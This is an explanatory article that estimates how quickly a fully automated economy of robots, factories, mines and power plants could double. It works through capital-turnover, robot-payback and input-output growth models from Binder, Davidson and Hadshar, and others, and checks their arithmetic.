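# How fast robots could build more robots and factories: estimating the doubling time of an automated industrial base

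## What is supposed to double, and what the estimates assume

A self-expanding industrial base is a set of mines, power plants, factories and robots that together can produce everything needed to build more of them. None exists today, because people still drive the trucks, fit the cables and mend the machines. A small literature, most of it written since 2023, estimates how fast such a base would grow if machines did all of that work. The estimates for present-day manufacturing methods are usually that physical output would double every year or two, compared with every few decades now.

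These estimates assume full automation, meaning that machines can do every physical and mental task that production requires. They describe how fast growth would be under that assumption, but not when full automation will arrive or whether people will let it proceed.

### Why industry has to wait for workers

Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its factory for humanoid robots, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI. To open a second RoboFab, the company would need a second set of machines and another 500 people. It could buy the machines, but it could hire the people only by drawing them out of other jobs, where they were also producing something. An economy as a whole cannot increase its workforce this way.

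An industrial base that doubles must double its gearbox plants, steelworks, copper mines and power stations as well as its robot factories, and all of these need workers. The workforce for a single product is modest. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

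Textbook growth theory puts the limit in a formula. Output Y depends on labour L and on the capital stock K, which is the machines, buildings and infrastructure in use at a given moment:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here A stands for the state of technology, and the exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Doubling the capital while the workforce stays the same multiplies output by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26%. Doubling it again raises output by another 26% but takes twice as much investment. Wear and tear grows in step with the capital, so eventually all investment goes to replacements. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes that today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and that most of the rest already goes to replacing worn-out equipment (Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an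 Industrial Explosion*; AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to do the work that people can do).

If factories can also make workers, labour becomes one more kind of equipment, and doubling everything, including robots, doubles output: 2^(1/3) × 2^(2/3) = 2. Growth then compounds at a steady rate as long as ores, energy and land last, and that rate depends on how quickly the equipment can produce an equal amount of new equipment. This is why Binder describes labour as "the critical brake on physical production". Today's robots have hardly eased this constraint. The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026), puts the world average at 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees.

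In this picture, the whole industrial network copies itself, rather than any single robot. A humanoid that could assemble another humanoid would still need 20 to 40 reducers (the precision gearboxes between motor and joint), along with motors, bearings, batteries and chips, each made in a plant with its own machine tools, materials and power supply. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, doubt that individual robots will ever replicate themselves. They picture machines in many factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that only the system as a whole reproduces itself. Much of the workforce would not look like people. Binder's list includes robotic arms on factory floors and self-driving excavators and cranes.

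### Growth rates and doubling times

All growth rates below are continuous rates per year. A quantity that starts at Q and grows at rate g reaches Q × e^(gt) after t years, so its doubling time is ln(2)/g, or about 0.693/g.

| Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Size after one year, starting from 1 | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 1.11 | 69 years |
| 0.35 | 2 years | 1.42 | 20 years |
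| 0.7 | 1 year | 2.01 | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 4.06 | 5 years |
| 7 | 36 days | 1,097 | 1 year |

The world's stock of industrial robots has lately grown at about the rate in the top row. Most estimates for full automation with present methods lie between 0.35 and 0.7. The bottom row is for much more speculative technology. Davidson and Hadshar think physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks, with machines far smaller than today's.

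News reports and statistical offices usually give yearly percentages instead. A yearly rise of r corresponds to a continuous growth rate of g = ln(1 + r), so a 9% rise is a rate of 0.086 and a doubling time of eight years. The two measures are nearly equal when growth is slow, but the gap widens as growth speeds up. A rate of 0.7 per year, for example, is a yearly increase of 101%, not 70%.

### Fixing what to count

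The claim that "the economy doubles in a year" is ambiguous unless it specifies what doubles. The number of robots, the value of capital, electricity output and gross domestic product (GDP) can grow at different rates in the same economy.

Binder has modelled the first years after full automation, starting from the current American economy. In the model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production grows much faster, from near zero to tens of millions of units over the first few of those years. Epoch AI puts the number of humanoids built in 2025 at 16,000, and going from there to 16 million a year takes ten doublings. If all ten happened in the four years in which electricity generation first doubles, each would take less than five months on average.

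The first robots would add very little to the total value of the capital stock. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder estimates that American productive capital, including public infrastructure, is worth about $34 trillion. A million robots at his central price of $30,000 each would be worth $30 billion, less than 0.1% of that. The robot population could therefore double several times without noticeably changing the total.

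GDP has a different problem because it adds things up by price. An economy that makes 100 machines and 100 haircuts a year, each selling for $1, has a GDP of $200. If machine output rises tenfold while the price of a machine falls to 10 cents, spending on machines is still $100 and GDP in current dollars is still $200. Statisticians correct for this by valuing both years at the same prices, but the result depends on which year's prices they choose. At the old prices GDP grows 5.5-fold, from $200 to $1,100. At the new prices it grows 1.8-fold, from $110 to $200. The number of machines grows tenfold either way. Full automation would cut the prices of most manufactured goods like this, and Binder does not convert his results into GDP. He measures physical output because, he argues, military power, jobs and material abundance all depend on how much gets built.

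These gaps arise because an economy that shifts from consumer goods to machinery must expand some industries much faster than others. Once the mix of industries has settled, every part can grow at the same rate, which economists call balanced growth, and the doubling time no longer depends on which physical quantity one counts. Binder's headline figure of about one year describes this settled state, so it is not a forecast for electricity, or for anything else, in the first year after automation.

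### A short history of the question

In a paper that appeared in English in 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how fast an economy can grow if it makes goods only out of other goods and reinvests everything. He assumed that labour could expand without limit, which was a poor description of any economy of his time but is close to what full automation would mean.

Wassily Leontief asked a more practical question about how much each industry buys from every other. From the 1930s on, he recorded the answers in input-output tables. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

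The economist Robin Hanson introduced machine workers in September 1998, when he announced a first draft of a growth model in which machines replace human labour rather than merely assist it (Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*). He wanted to know how such machines would affect growth, wages and population, and he already thought that steady growth rates could rise tenfold or more. In the later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, usually dated 2001, computers first take the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and wages rise with computer productivity. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall.

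Hanson worked with broad aggregates rather than mines and factories. In long interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, Carl Shulman discussed how quickly physical robots and factories could double once AI systems could direct the work. Davidson and Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought in May 2025, split that question into three parts: how fast the loop of robots building robots would run at first, how quickly it would speed up, and where it would stop speeding up. They describe three stages, starting with human labourers who follow AI instructions, then fully autonomous robot factories, and finally nanotechnology. They call the work a "rough research note" and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods. They tentatively estimate an initial doubling time on the order of a year with current physical technology.

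Binder's 2026 series grew out of a project that Holden Karnofsky started, and it combines von Neumann's question with Leontief's tables. The first part covers the maximum growth rate of a fully automated economy that uses today's production methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* covers how quickly the existing American economy could reach that rate, given that it makes too little machinery and raw metal and too many consumer goods and services. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* covers how much faster growth could become if producers redesigned their methods around machines.

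### What the authors hold fixed

The estimates by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar both assume full automation, but they differ in what they hold constant. In the first part of his series, Binder assumes that the research needed for AI and robotic workers is already complete and that no other technology improves. Davidson and Hadshar also start from current physical technology, but they assume that robots become cheaper to make as more are produced. Denain and Rivière do not assume full automation. In their report, human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion, and they mostly set aside the possibility that robots help to build robots. Their production figures therefore apply to the years before robots can build more robots without human labor, and can't be used to test Binder's estimates.

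Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that such a forecast is implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen. He says the forecast may be right, but that it is then "a claim about technology rather than economics". This seems fair, but it shifts most of the disagreement to whether full automation will happen, which his tables cannot settle. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft marked "very preliminary", Jones and Tonetti (2026) start from the historical record of automation in American industries and argue that "weak links" limit the growth explosion, because slow tasks hold back output however fast the other tasks become. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), wrote that the analyses show that an industrial explosion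 is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

### How fast robots double today

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. They relied on a September 2024 IFR release (also on IFR's *Top 5 Robot Trends 2023* page), which gives 4,281,585 robots working in factories in 2023. Earlier IFR data support the six-year figure. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) gives 2,439,543 robots at the end of 2018, after a 15% rise that year, which implies about 2.1 million at the end of 2017, about half the 2023 number.

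Newer figures show slower growth. The stock of factory robots reached 5 million at the end of 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That is slightly more than double the 2018 figure, which implies a doubling time of just under seven years. The stock grew 9% in 2025, and at that rate the next doubling would take about eight years.

These figures cover only industrial robots, which IFR (2026) defines as reprogrammable manipulators with three or more axes. They exclude drones, robot vacuum cleaners and walking machines. They also measure the stock of robots, which can grow at a quite different rate from yearly production. Factories installed 422,271 industrial robots in 2018 and just over 600,000 in 2025, an increase of about 42%, while the stock doubled. The stock grows as long as new robots outnumber scrapped ones, even if production does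 not increase.

Denain and Rivière track yearly production and include the other kinds of robot. Their doubling times come from the trend from 2022 to 2025. The first two rows below follow from IFR's totals for 2018 and 2025.

| What is counted | Latest figure (2025) | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million | just under 7 years | IFR |
| Industrial robots installed per year | just over 600,000 | about 14 years | IFR |
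| Robotic arms produced per year | 570,000 | about 8 years | Denain and Rivière |
| Wheeled robots produced per year | 33 million | 3.5 years | Denain and Rivière |
| Drones produced per year | 16 million | 2.7 years | Denain and Rivière |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) produced per year | 81,000 | 10 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Humanoids produced per year | 16,000 | 6 months | Denain and Rivière |

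Denain and Rivière summarise their five robot types with an average doubling time of about three years. The unweighted mean is 38 months, which counts humanoids as much as robotic arms, even though factories make 35 times as many arms. Weighting by units would not help much, since the largest category consists mostly of robot vacuums. The average describes a varied product market fairly well but is a poor guide to industrial capacity. The six-month figure for humanoids deserves even less weight. It starts from a tiny base, and Denain and Rivière point out that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because today's models do little useful work. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more.

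These numbers reflect demand for robots, not how fast industry could make them if it tried. In 2025 installations rose by 20% in China and fell by 19% in Japan, and the fall in Japan did not reflect any loss of manufacturing ability. Demand depends on the fairly narrow range of jobs that robots can do so far. It would be different for a machine that could do most manual work, so the historical doubling time of six or seven years is only weak evidence against a doubling time of one year under full automation.

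## A first estimate from capital turnover and robot payback

A quick way to estimate how fast industry could copy itself is to compare what it produces in a year with the value of its buildings and machines. Davidson and Hadshar do this in an appendix to their note and make a similar calculation for a single humanoid robot. After some adjustments, both calculations give a doubling time of about a year or less.

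### Output per dollar of capital

Capital turnover is the value of a year's output divided by the value of the capital that produces it. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of factory equipment a year can produce its own equivalent in one year, or in two years at half that output.

Davidson and Hadshar apply this to all of American manufacturing, using figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In 2022, the sector produced $2.6 trillion of value from $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Dividing capital by output gives 2.1, which they interpret as a doubling time of about two years.

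Their note gives both figures in billions of dollars, but they must mean trillions, since American factories produce $2.6 billion of value in under nine hours. *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars*, a table of BEA data in the Economic Report of the President (2025), puts the value produced in 2022 at $2,684.5 billion, which barely changes the result. The note also inverts the formula for the doubling time, giving it as value produced divided by capital. That would give 0.48 years, or about six months, but the note's worked calculation correctly divides capital by value produced.

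"Value" here means value added, a firm's sales minus what it spends on materials, energy and services from other firms. FRED's *Value Added by Industry*, a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, divides it into employees' pay, taxes less subsidies, and gross operating surplus, which is roughly what remains for the owners before depreciation. The two-year figure therefore treats wages as money that could buy new capital, which makes sense only if machines do the work at almost no cost.

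It also assumes that new capital sits idle until a complete second set is ready. If every new machine starts work at once and its output also goes into new machines, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 per year, and

doubling time = 0.693 × 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 1.4 years.

Real factories would fall somewhere in between, because half a factory produces nothing.

American manufacturing grows far more slowly than this, partly because workers are scarce and partly because, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, only a small part of its capital makes more capital. Little money goes into new plants. FRED's *Private fixed investment* series puts investment in manufacturing buildings at $124.5 billion in 2022, less than 5% of the value that manufacturers added that year. That figure excludes spending on machinery.

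### From two years to one

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and rushing them may cost more. They consider this a small factor because some very ambitious projects have taken less than a year.

Labour matters more, because Davidson and Hadshar put it at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If machines cost as much as the workers they replaced, only $1.3 trillion would be left for new capital, and the continuous doubling time would rise from 1.4 to 2.9 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to cost less than the workers, and they think running factories day and night would more than make up for the robots' cost.

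Binder's model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* supports this conclusion, though mostly because machine labour is cheap. Paying for robots and computing lowers his growth rate by less than a tenth. Moving from current hours to emergency operation, in which plants run around the clock except for maintenance, raises it by about 40%. That more than offsets the reduction, though it would not offset a halving of the growth rate.

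The largest adjustment is for better management. Davidson and Hadshar think AI systems in charge of factories and robots might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They estimate that AI direction could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, by raising average workers and firms to the level of the best. Together these would give a factor of six, which they reduce because new factories are hard to build quickly. Dividing two years by two to four gives 6 to 12 months, which is how they reach "roughly 1 year or less".

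Without the management factor, the estimate stays between 1.4 and 2 years, so the result depends heavily on that factor. The evidence for it is fairly weak because it comes from differences in productivity between existing workers and between existing firms, and the best firms may have better equipment. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that AI would improve equipment more slowly than planning. It is also unclear how much better workers would raise the output of a plant whose machines already limit its speed. Doubling an operator's skill, for example, will not double the amount of iron a blast furnace makes. Binder adds this kind of productivity gain only in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*.

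### A robot that pays for itself

For the second calculation, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots arrive tomorrow that can do every physical task as well as a person and cost the same as today's robots. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night, which they count as three times the hours, and AI direction would make it twice as productive per hour as the average worker, so its work would be worth 6 × $40,000 = $240,000 a year. Humanoids currently cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce. At $100,000, a robot would pay for itself in five months.

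Binder gets a payback time of six weeks. He values the robot's work at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year, or about $260,000. He assumes a production cost of $30,000 because a humanoid needs much the same parts as a car, so car-like production volumes should bring car-like prices. He notes that Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. The two calculations nearly agree on the value of a robot's work, and almost all of the difference in payback time comes from the robot's price. With Binder's price, Davidson and Hadshar would also get between six and seven weeks.

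Binder uses these payback times only to show that machine labour would be cheap. He does not treat them as doubling times, even though a robot that earns its own price in six weeks can apparently buy a second robot. His doubling time for the whole economy is about a year.

### Why a short payback does not mean a short doubling time

A robot's owner can buy another robot quickly because the robot factory, the steelworks and the power station already exist. The second robot also needs somewhere to work. Adding one robot takes little new industrial capacity or workspace, but an economy that doubles its number of robots needs much more of both.

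In Binder's model, about 10 cents' worth of robots can replace a dollar of physical labour per year. If half of manufacturing's $2.6 trillion of value added pays for labour, and all of that labour is physical, a full set of robots would cost about $130 billion. The plant and machinery around them is worth $5.4 trillion, about 40 times as much. Manufacturers could double their robots in weeks and still have almost no more furnaces, presses or assembly lines for them to operate.

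Existing factories can hide this for a while. Todd (2025) argues in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converting existing plants, mainly car factories, could bring humanoid production to a billion a year within five years. He expects the scale-up to take much longer without car factories. In the version on the website of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he calculates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled annually, as Tesla's car production did in many years. He expects AI and robots to shorten this.

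Davidson and Hadshar correct their five-month figure to account for the cost of building new factories. The $100,000 price of a robot includes only a share of the cost of the factory that made it. If the owner recovers that cost over ten years, each year's output has to pay for a tenth of the factory. If everything has to double in one year, that year's output has to pay for a whole second factory, so the share added to each robot's price is ten times as large. For a two-year doubling time, it is five times as large.

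They argue that a two-year doubling is affordable, because a robot would produce six times as much value in two years as in five months, while its factory costs would be only five times as high. But two years is 4.8 times five months, not six, so the robot would earn $480,000, slightly less than the $500,000 it would cost if its whole price consisted of factory costs. This error hardly affects the conclusion, since the robot's earnings would match its cost at a doubling time of just over two years.

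Their rule also makes it possible to solve for the doubling time directly. Let P be the price of a robot, W the yearly value of its work, N the number of years over which owners normally recover the cost of a factory, and T the doubling time. If the whole price consists of factory costs, the robot costs P × N/T and earns W × T before the next doubling. Setting these equal gives

T = √(N × P/W).

The doubling time grows only with the square root of the payback time, P/W. The table shows the results when N is ten years. Its middle row halves the robot's price, because Davidson and Hadshar suggest that human cognitive labour might be half the cost of making a robot, and AI would do that work almost for free.

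| Assumptions | Robot price | Yearly value of work | Payback time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | 2.0 years |
| The same, without human cognitive labour | $50,000 | $240,000 | 2.5 months | 1.4 years |
| Binder | $30,000 | $260,000 | 6 weeks | 1.1 years |

This is a rough rule, and treating the whole price as factory cost is a strong assumption. If only half of the $100,000 were factory cost and the rest stayed the same, the doubling time in the top row would be about 1.6 years. But the plants that make a robot's steel and motors would also have to double, so counting the whole price is probably more accurate for an entire economy. In any case, cutting the payback time from five months to six weeks only about halves the doubling time.

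Davidson and Hadshar also correct for the added cost of building quickly. A new factory currently takes one to two years to build, and doubling the robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks, at very high cost if possible at all. They judge that both corrections stop mattering at a doubling time of around two years, so they raise their estimate to one to two years. They then halve it to account for savings on cognitive labour, which gives about one year or less. By the square-root rule, halving the price would shorten the doubling time by only about 30%, so one to two years seems the safer reading of their numbers. They give this method less weight than capital turnover. Their appendix ends with an estimate "on the order of a few years", longer than the year or so in their main text.

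The payback estimate is also weak because it values a robot's work at market wages, which can change. A robot earns $30 an hour only while people doing the same job earn that much. Todd projects that mass production could bring the cost of a humanoid below $10,000 and its operating cost below $1 an hour. If competition pushed the price of the work down to $1 an hour, a robot working nonstop would earn $8,760 a year, and even a $10,000 robot would take about 14 months to pay for itself.

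Firms would keep adding robots until a dollar spent on robots earned no more than a dollar spent on other equipment. In an economy that reinvests everything and grows at 0.5 per year, equipment has to earn about 50% of its price each year, plus enough to cover wear. A $30,000 robot that loses 15% of its value a year would then rent for about $19,500 a year, or $2.20 an hour, and would pay for itself in a year and a half. The growth rate would then determine the payback time, so the payback time would no longer be separate evidence about growth.

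### What the manufacturing figures leave out

The turnover estimate relies less on wages, but it leaves out depreciation, the yearly loss of capital to wear and ageing. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%. If manufacturing capital were half equipment and half structures, the stock would lose 6–12% of its value each year. Subtracting that from the growth rate of 0.48 a year raises the doubling time from 1.4 years to between 1.6 and 1.9.

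Much of what manufacturers produce also can't serve as capital. Non-durable goods such as food, paper and chemicals made up 48% of manufacturing value added in 2022, according to the Economic Report of the President. Some of these go into buildings and machines, but a food plant can't make machine tools. Treating all $2.6 trillion as potential capital assumes that industry has already switched to making capital goods.

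The most serious problem is deciding which industries to count. Factories need ore, electricity and buildings, but the $5.4 trillion does not include the mines, power stations and construction equipment that supply them. The same formula gives very different answers for other industries. American construction firms added $1,114 billion of value in 2022 with only $458 billion of their own capital, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a commercial copy of BEA data. This implies that construction could double in under four months, which is unrealistic because builders use cement, steel and machinery that other industries make. In Binder's data, electricity has about $7.60 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, so the power system would need more than five years to double even if all its revenue went into new plant.

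Binder follows purchases through the whole economy, so he doesn't have to choose one industry. He includes depreciation and about $7 trillion of public infrastructure. Assuming free labour and current operating hours, he gets a growth rate of 0.61 per year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. The simple turnover estimate comes fairly close to this, but partly by luck, because it leaves out both depreciation, which would slow growth, and construction, which would speed it up. The two estimates are also not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit the idea for the turnover calculation to Binder and to Constantin Arnscheidt, who did earlier work on Binder's project.

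## Counting every input with input-output tables

Input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other, so the calculation includes indirect inputs such as the ore used to make steel and the power station that supplies a smelter. Combined with figures for the capital each industry uses, the tables give the maximum growth rate, which is the fastest steady growth that an economy's production methods allow when it reinvests all its output. Binder calculates a doubling time of between nine months and 1.2 years for a fully automated American economy working around the clock.

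### What the tables record

The Bureau of Economic Analysis leaflet *Input-Output Accounts* (2021) sums up the American tables as "Who sells what to whom". The supply tables give the value of all the goods and services available in the country, including imports. The use tables show who buys them: other industries, households, governments or foreigners.

BEA publishes the tables at four levels of detail, from 15 broad groups to 402 industries. It generally produces the most detailed version only for years ending in 2 or 7. These tables take years to compile, and Binder notes that the latest detailed set covers 2017. Older tables go back to 1947, but the earliest divide the economy into only 46 industries.

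Each column of a use table lists the inputs that one industry buys. If carmakers sold $100 billion of cars and bought $8 billion of steel, each dollar of cars would require 8 cents of steel. The column for steel mills then lists the ore, coal and electricity used to make that steel, and the columns for mines and power stations list the inputs used to produce those.

The inputs listed for each industry include only what production uses up. A press that stamps car doors lasts for years, so it is not listed as an input to cars. Separate statistics give each industry's stock of equipment and buildings. A growing economy has to add to that stock as well as supply the listed inputs.

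### From the tables to a growth rate

If nobody consumes or exports anything, an industry's output has only three possible uses:

output = intermediate inputs + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital needed

Intermediate inputs are the products that other industries use up. The last term follows from the definition of growth. If all industries together need $50 billion of machine tools and the economy grows at 0.5 per year, toolmakers must supply $25 billion of additional tools each year. The maximum growth rate is the rate at which the equation holds for steel, cement, electricity and every other product at once.

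A simple example is an economy that makes only electricity and machines. Making one unit of machines uses up 0.2 units of electricity. Generating one unit of electricity a year requires a stock of 4 units of machines, and making one unit of machines a year requires a stock of 1. The machines include the robots that do the work, and we assume for now that nothing wears out.

To make 100 units of machines a year, this economy needs 20 units of electricity. Its power stations therefore contain 20 × 4 = 80 units of machines, and its machine factories contain 100. Together, 180 units of machines produce 100 new ones a year:

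growth rate = 100/180 = 1/1.8 = 0.56 per year

The doubling time is 0.693 × 1.8, or 1.25 years. Counting only the machine factories, where 100 units make 100 more each year, would give about eight months.

If 5% of all machines wear out each year, 9 of the 100 new units replace worn-out ones. The other 91 add to the stock, so growth falls to 0.51 per year and the doubling time rises to about 1.4 years.

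Suppose instead that nothing wears out but engineers halve the capital that electricity needs, from 4 units to 2. Power stations then contain 40 units of machines rather than 80, and growth rises to 100/140 = 0.71 per year. Halving the capital in machine factories would raise growth slightly more, to 100/130 = 0.77. Neither change doubles the growth rate, because each affects only part of the capital.

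### Why one mix of industries grows fastest

The rate of 0.56 requires the right balance between power stations and factories. The table shows what happens if the same 180 units of machines are split differently between the two at the start.

| Machines in power stations | Machines in factories | New machines the electricity allows | New machines the factories can make | Growth rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
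| 40 | 140 | 50 | 140 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.56 |
| 120 | 60 | 150 | 60 | 0.33 |

In the top row, most factories stand idle for lack of power. In the bottom row, the power stations generate more electricity than the factories can use. The scarcest input limits growth, so the economy grows fastest with the mix that leaves no input scarcer than the others. An economy with a different mix can move towards this one by sending new machines where they are in short supply, though this takes years in a real economy.

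With hundreds of industries, the same calculation needs matrices. Let x be the list of all outputs. For each unit of output, the matrix A gives the inputs that production uses up, D gives the yearly replacement of worn-out capital, and B gives the capital in use. The equation above becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

and rearranging it, with I as the identity matrix, gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹ B x = (1/g) x.

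The inverse matrix adds up inputs across the whole supply chain, including the steel in the trucks that carry ore to make more steel. In the equation, x is an eigenvector, a list of outputs that the matrix on the left rescales without changing its proportions. If every industry depends directly or indirectly on every other, then by the Perron–Frobenius theorem only one set of proportions satisfies the equation without negative outputs. In the two-industry example, 1/g is 1.8.

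Von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, proved a more general version, first presented at Princeton in 1932. His economy can make each good in several ways, and unprofitable methods go unused. He assumed constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles the output. Several mixes may then reach the maximum growth rate, but that rate is unique. He also proved that the interest rate in such an economy equals its growth rate.

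### Binder's model of the American economy

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which Binder revised in May 2026, applies this method to the 2017 tables. It uses the 398 industries, out of 402, that have a matching product in the tables. Unlike von Neumann, Binder gives each industry a single recipe.

The capital data are much coarser. BEA reports capital for only about 70 groups of industries, so every industry in a group is assigned the same capital per dollar of output. Binder breaks this capital down using BEA's figures for about 60 types of asset, and matches each type to the industry that makes it. The public infrastructure in his figures consists of $4.9 trillion of roads, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of publicly owned power plants and grids.

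Two new industries replace human labour, one making robots and one running data centres. Since no statistics exist for a large robot industry, Binder builds its recipe of inputs from 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment, and assigns the industry the capital of a car factory. A $30,000 robot working nonstop replaces about four full-time workers.

For computing, he starts from an estimate by Carlsmith (2020) that 10¹⁵ operations per second could match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so one server running all year could replace about 130 workers. Including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs about $425,000.

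The model has four levels of utilisation. At "current", plants keep their present hours and output. At "full production", they keep the same shifts but use every machine throughout. At "emergency", they work around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, and at the highest level they run 168 hours a week without stopping. A steel mill uses as much ore per tonne at night as during the day, so higher utilisation reduces only the capital needed per tonne.

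The table shows how the growth rate changes as Binder adds one cost after another.

| Growth rate (per year) | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With dearer mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With building delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
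| Doubling time with all of these | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Robots could change tools and do repairs faster than people, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. The right-hand column also relies on long hours outside manufacturing. Construction firms work about 40 hours a week and would have to run their equipment more than four times as long, while utilities already run the equivalent of 140 hours and could add only a fifth more.

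All these rates assume that people consume nothing. Any output that goes to households slows growth, so the rates are upper limits for these production methods.

### What if robots and computing cost more?

In Binder's model, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, before mining costs and delays, and raises the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years. At current hours, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. These results do not support Binder's statement in August 2026 that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect the growth rate significantly.

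The reason is easiest to see in 1/g, which is roughly the number of years of output that the economy holds as capital. At emergency utilisation, it is 1.18 years with free labour and 1.27 years with robots and computing, so robots and computing add only 0.09 years at their expected price. At ten times that price, they add 0.9 years, which raises the total to about 2.1 years and lowers the growth rate to 0.48 per year, close to Binder's figure.

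In the tenfold case, each robot costs $300,000. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the cost of today's humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is above Davidson and Hadshar's range. If that is right, the pessimistic case roughly assumes that mass production never makes robots cheaper. That seems unlikely, but even then the economy would double in about a year and a half.

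Computing is harder to bound because Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spans four orders of magnitude. If that range extends equally far above and below the value Binder uses, its upper end is 100 times that value. Computing makes up at least a third of the capital that replaces labour in the model. By the same arithmetic, a hundredfold increase in computing would add about three years to 1/g and cut growth to roughly 0.2 per year, which gives a doubling time of three years or more.

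Binder, who posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, accepts a version of this point. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that computing costs 1,000 times higher could be "a strong drag on economic growth", but he expects them to fall soon. The result therefore depends on how efficient AI workers are when full automation begins.

### What the fastest-growing economy makes

An economy growing at its maximum rate would have a very different mix of output from today's. The table compares the shares of output in the model, using Binder's central costs for robots and computing.

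| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The six existing industries grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Robots make up a very small share, so an economy full of robots would still mostly make buildings, machines and metal. Binder warns against taking the percentages literally, because they are based on today's prices, which would change a great deal. The relative increases, such as the 16-fold rise in machinery's share, are more informative.

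Most consumer goods drop out because no factory needs them to produce anything. *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model* (Hamburger, Thompson and Weil, 1966) suggests weighing the mix of goods as well as the growth rate. Its example compares an economy that is half guns and grows at 25% with one that is mostly butter and grows at 6%. The paper also warns of "rabbit rates". If rabbits can multiply without help from the rest of the economy, and faster than anything else, a search for the highest growth rate will find the growth rate of rabbits. Binder's result is more useful than a rabbit rate because machinery, metals and buildings can make almost anything else, but it does not mean that the supply of food or medical care would double every year.

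### Results for other countries

Binder also calculated the maximum growth rate for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 tables with 45 industries and assuming free labour and current hours. Binder sets aside Ireland, where multinational firms book profits from elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look wrong. Growth rates for the other 16 countries range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. These rates correspond to doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years.

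This makes it unlikely that the American result is due to an oddity of American industry or statistics. It is a weaker test of the method, because the method is nearly the same in every country. The sample also leaves out China, which is the world's largest manufacturer, and poorer countries in general. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder suggests that developing countries might have faster maximum rates because they use more labour and less capital, but he could not find tables detailed enough to check this.

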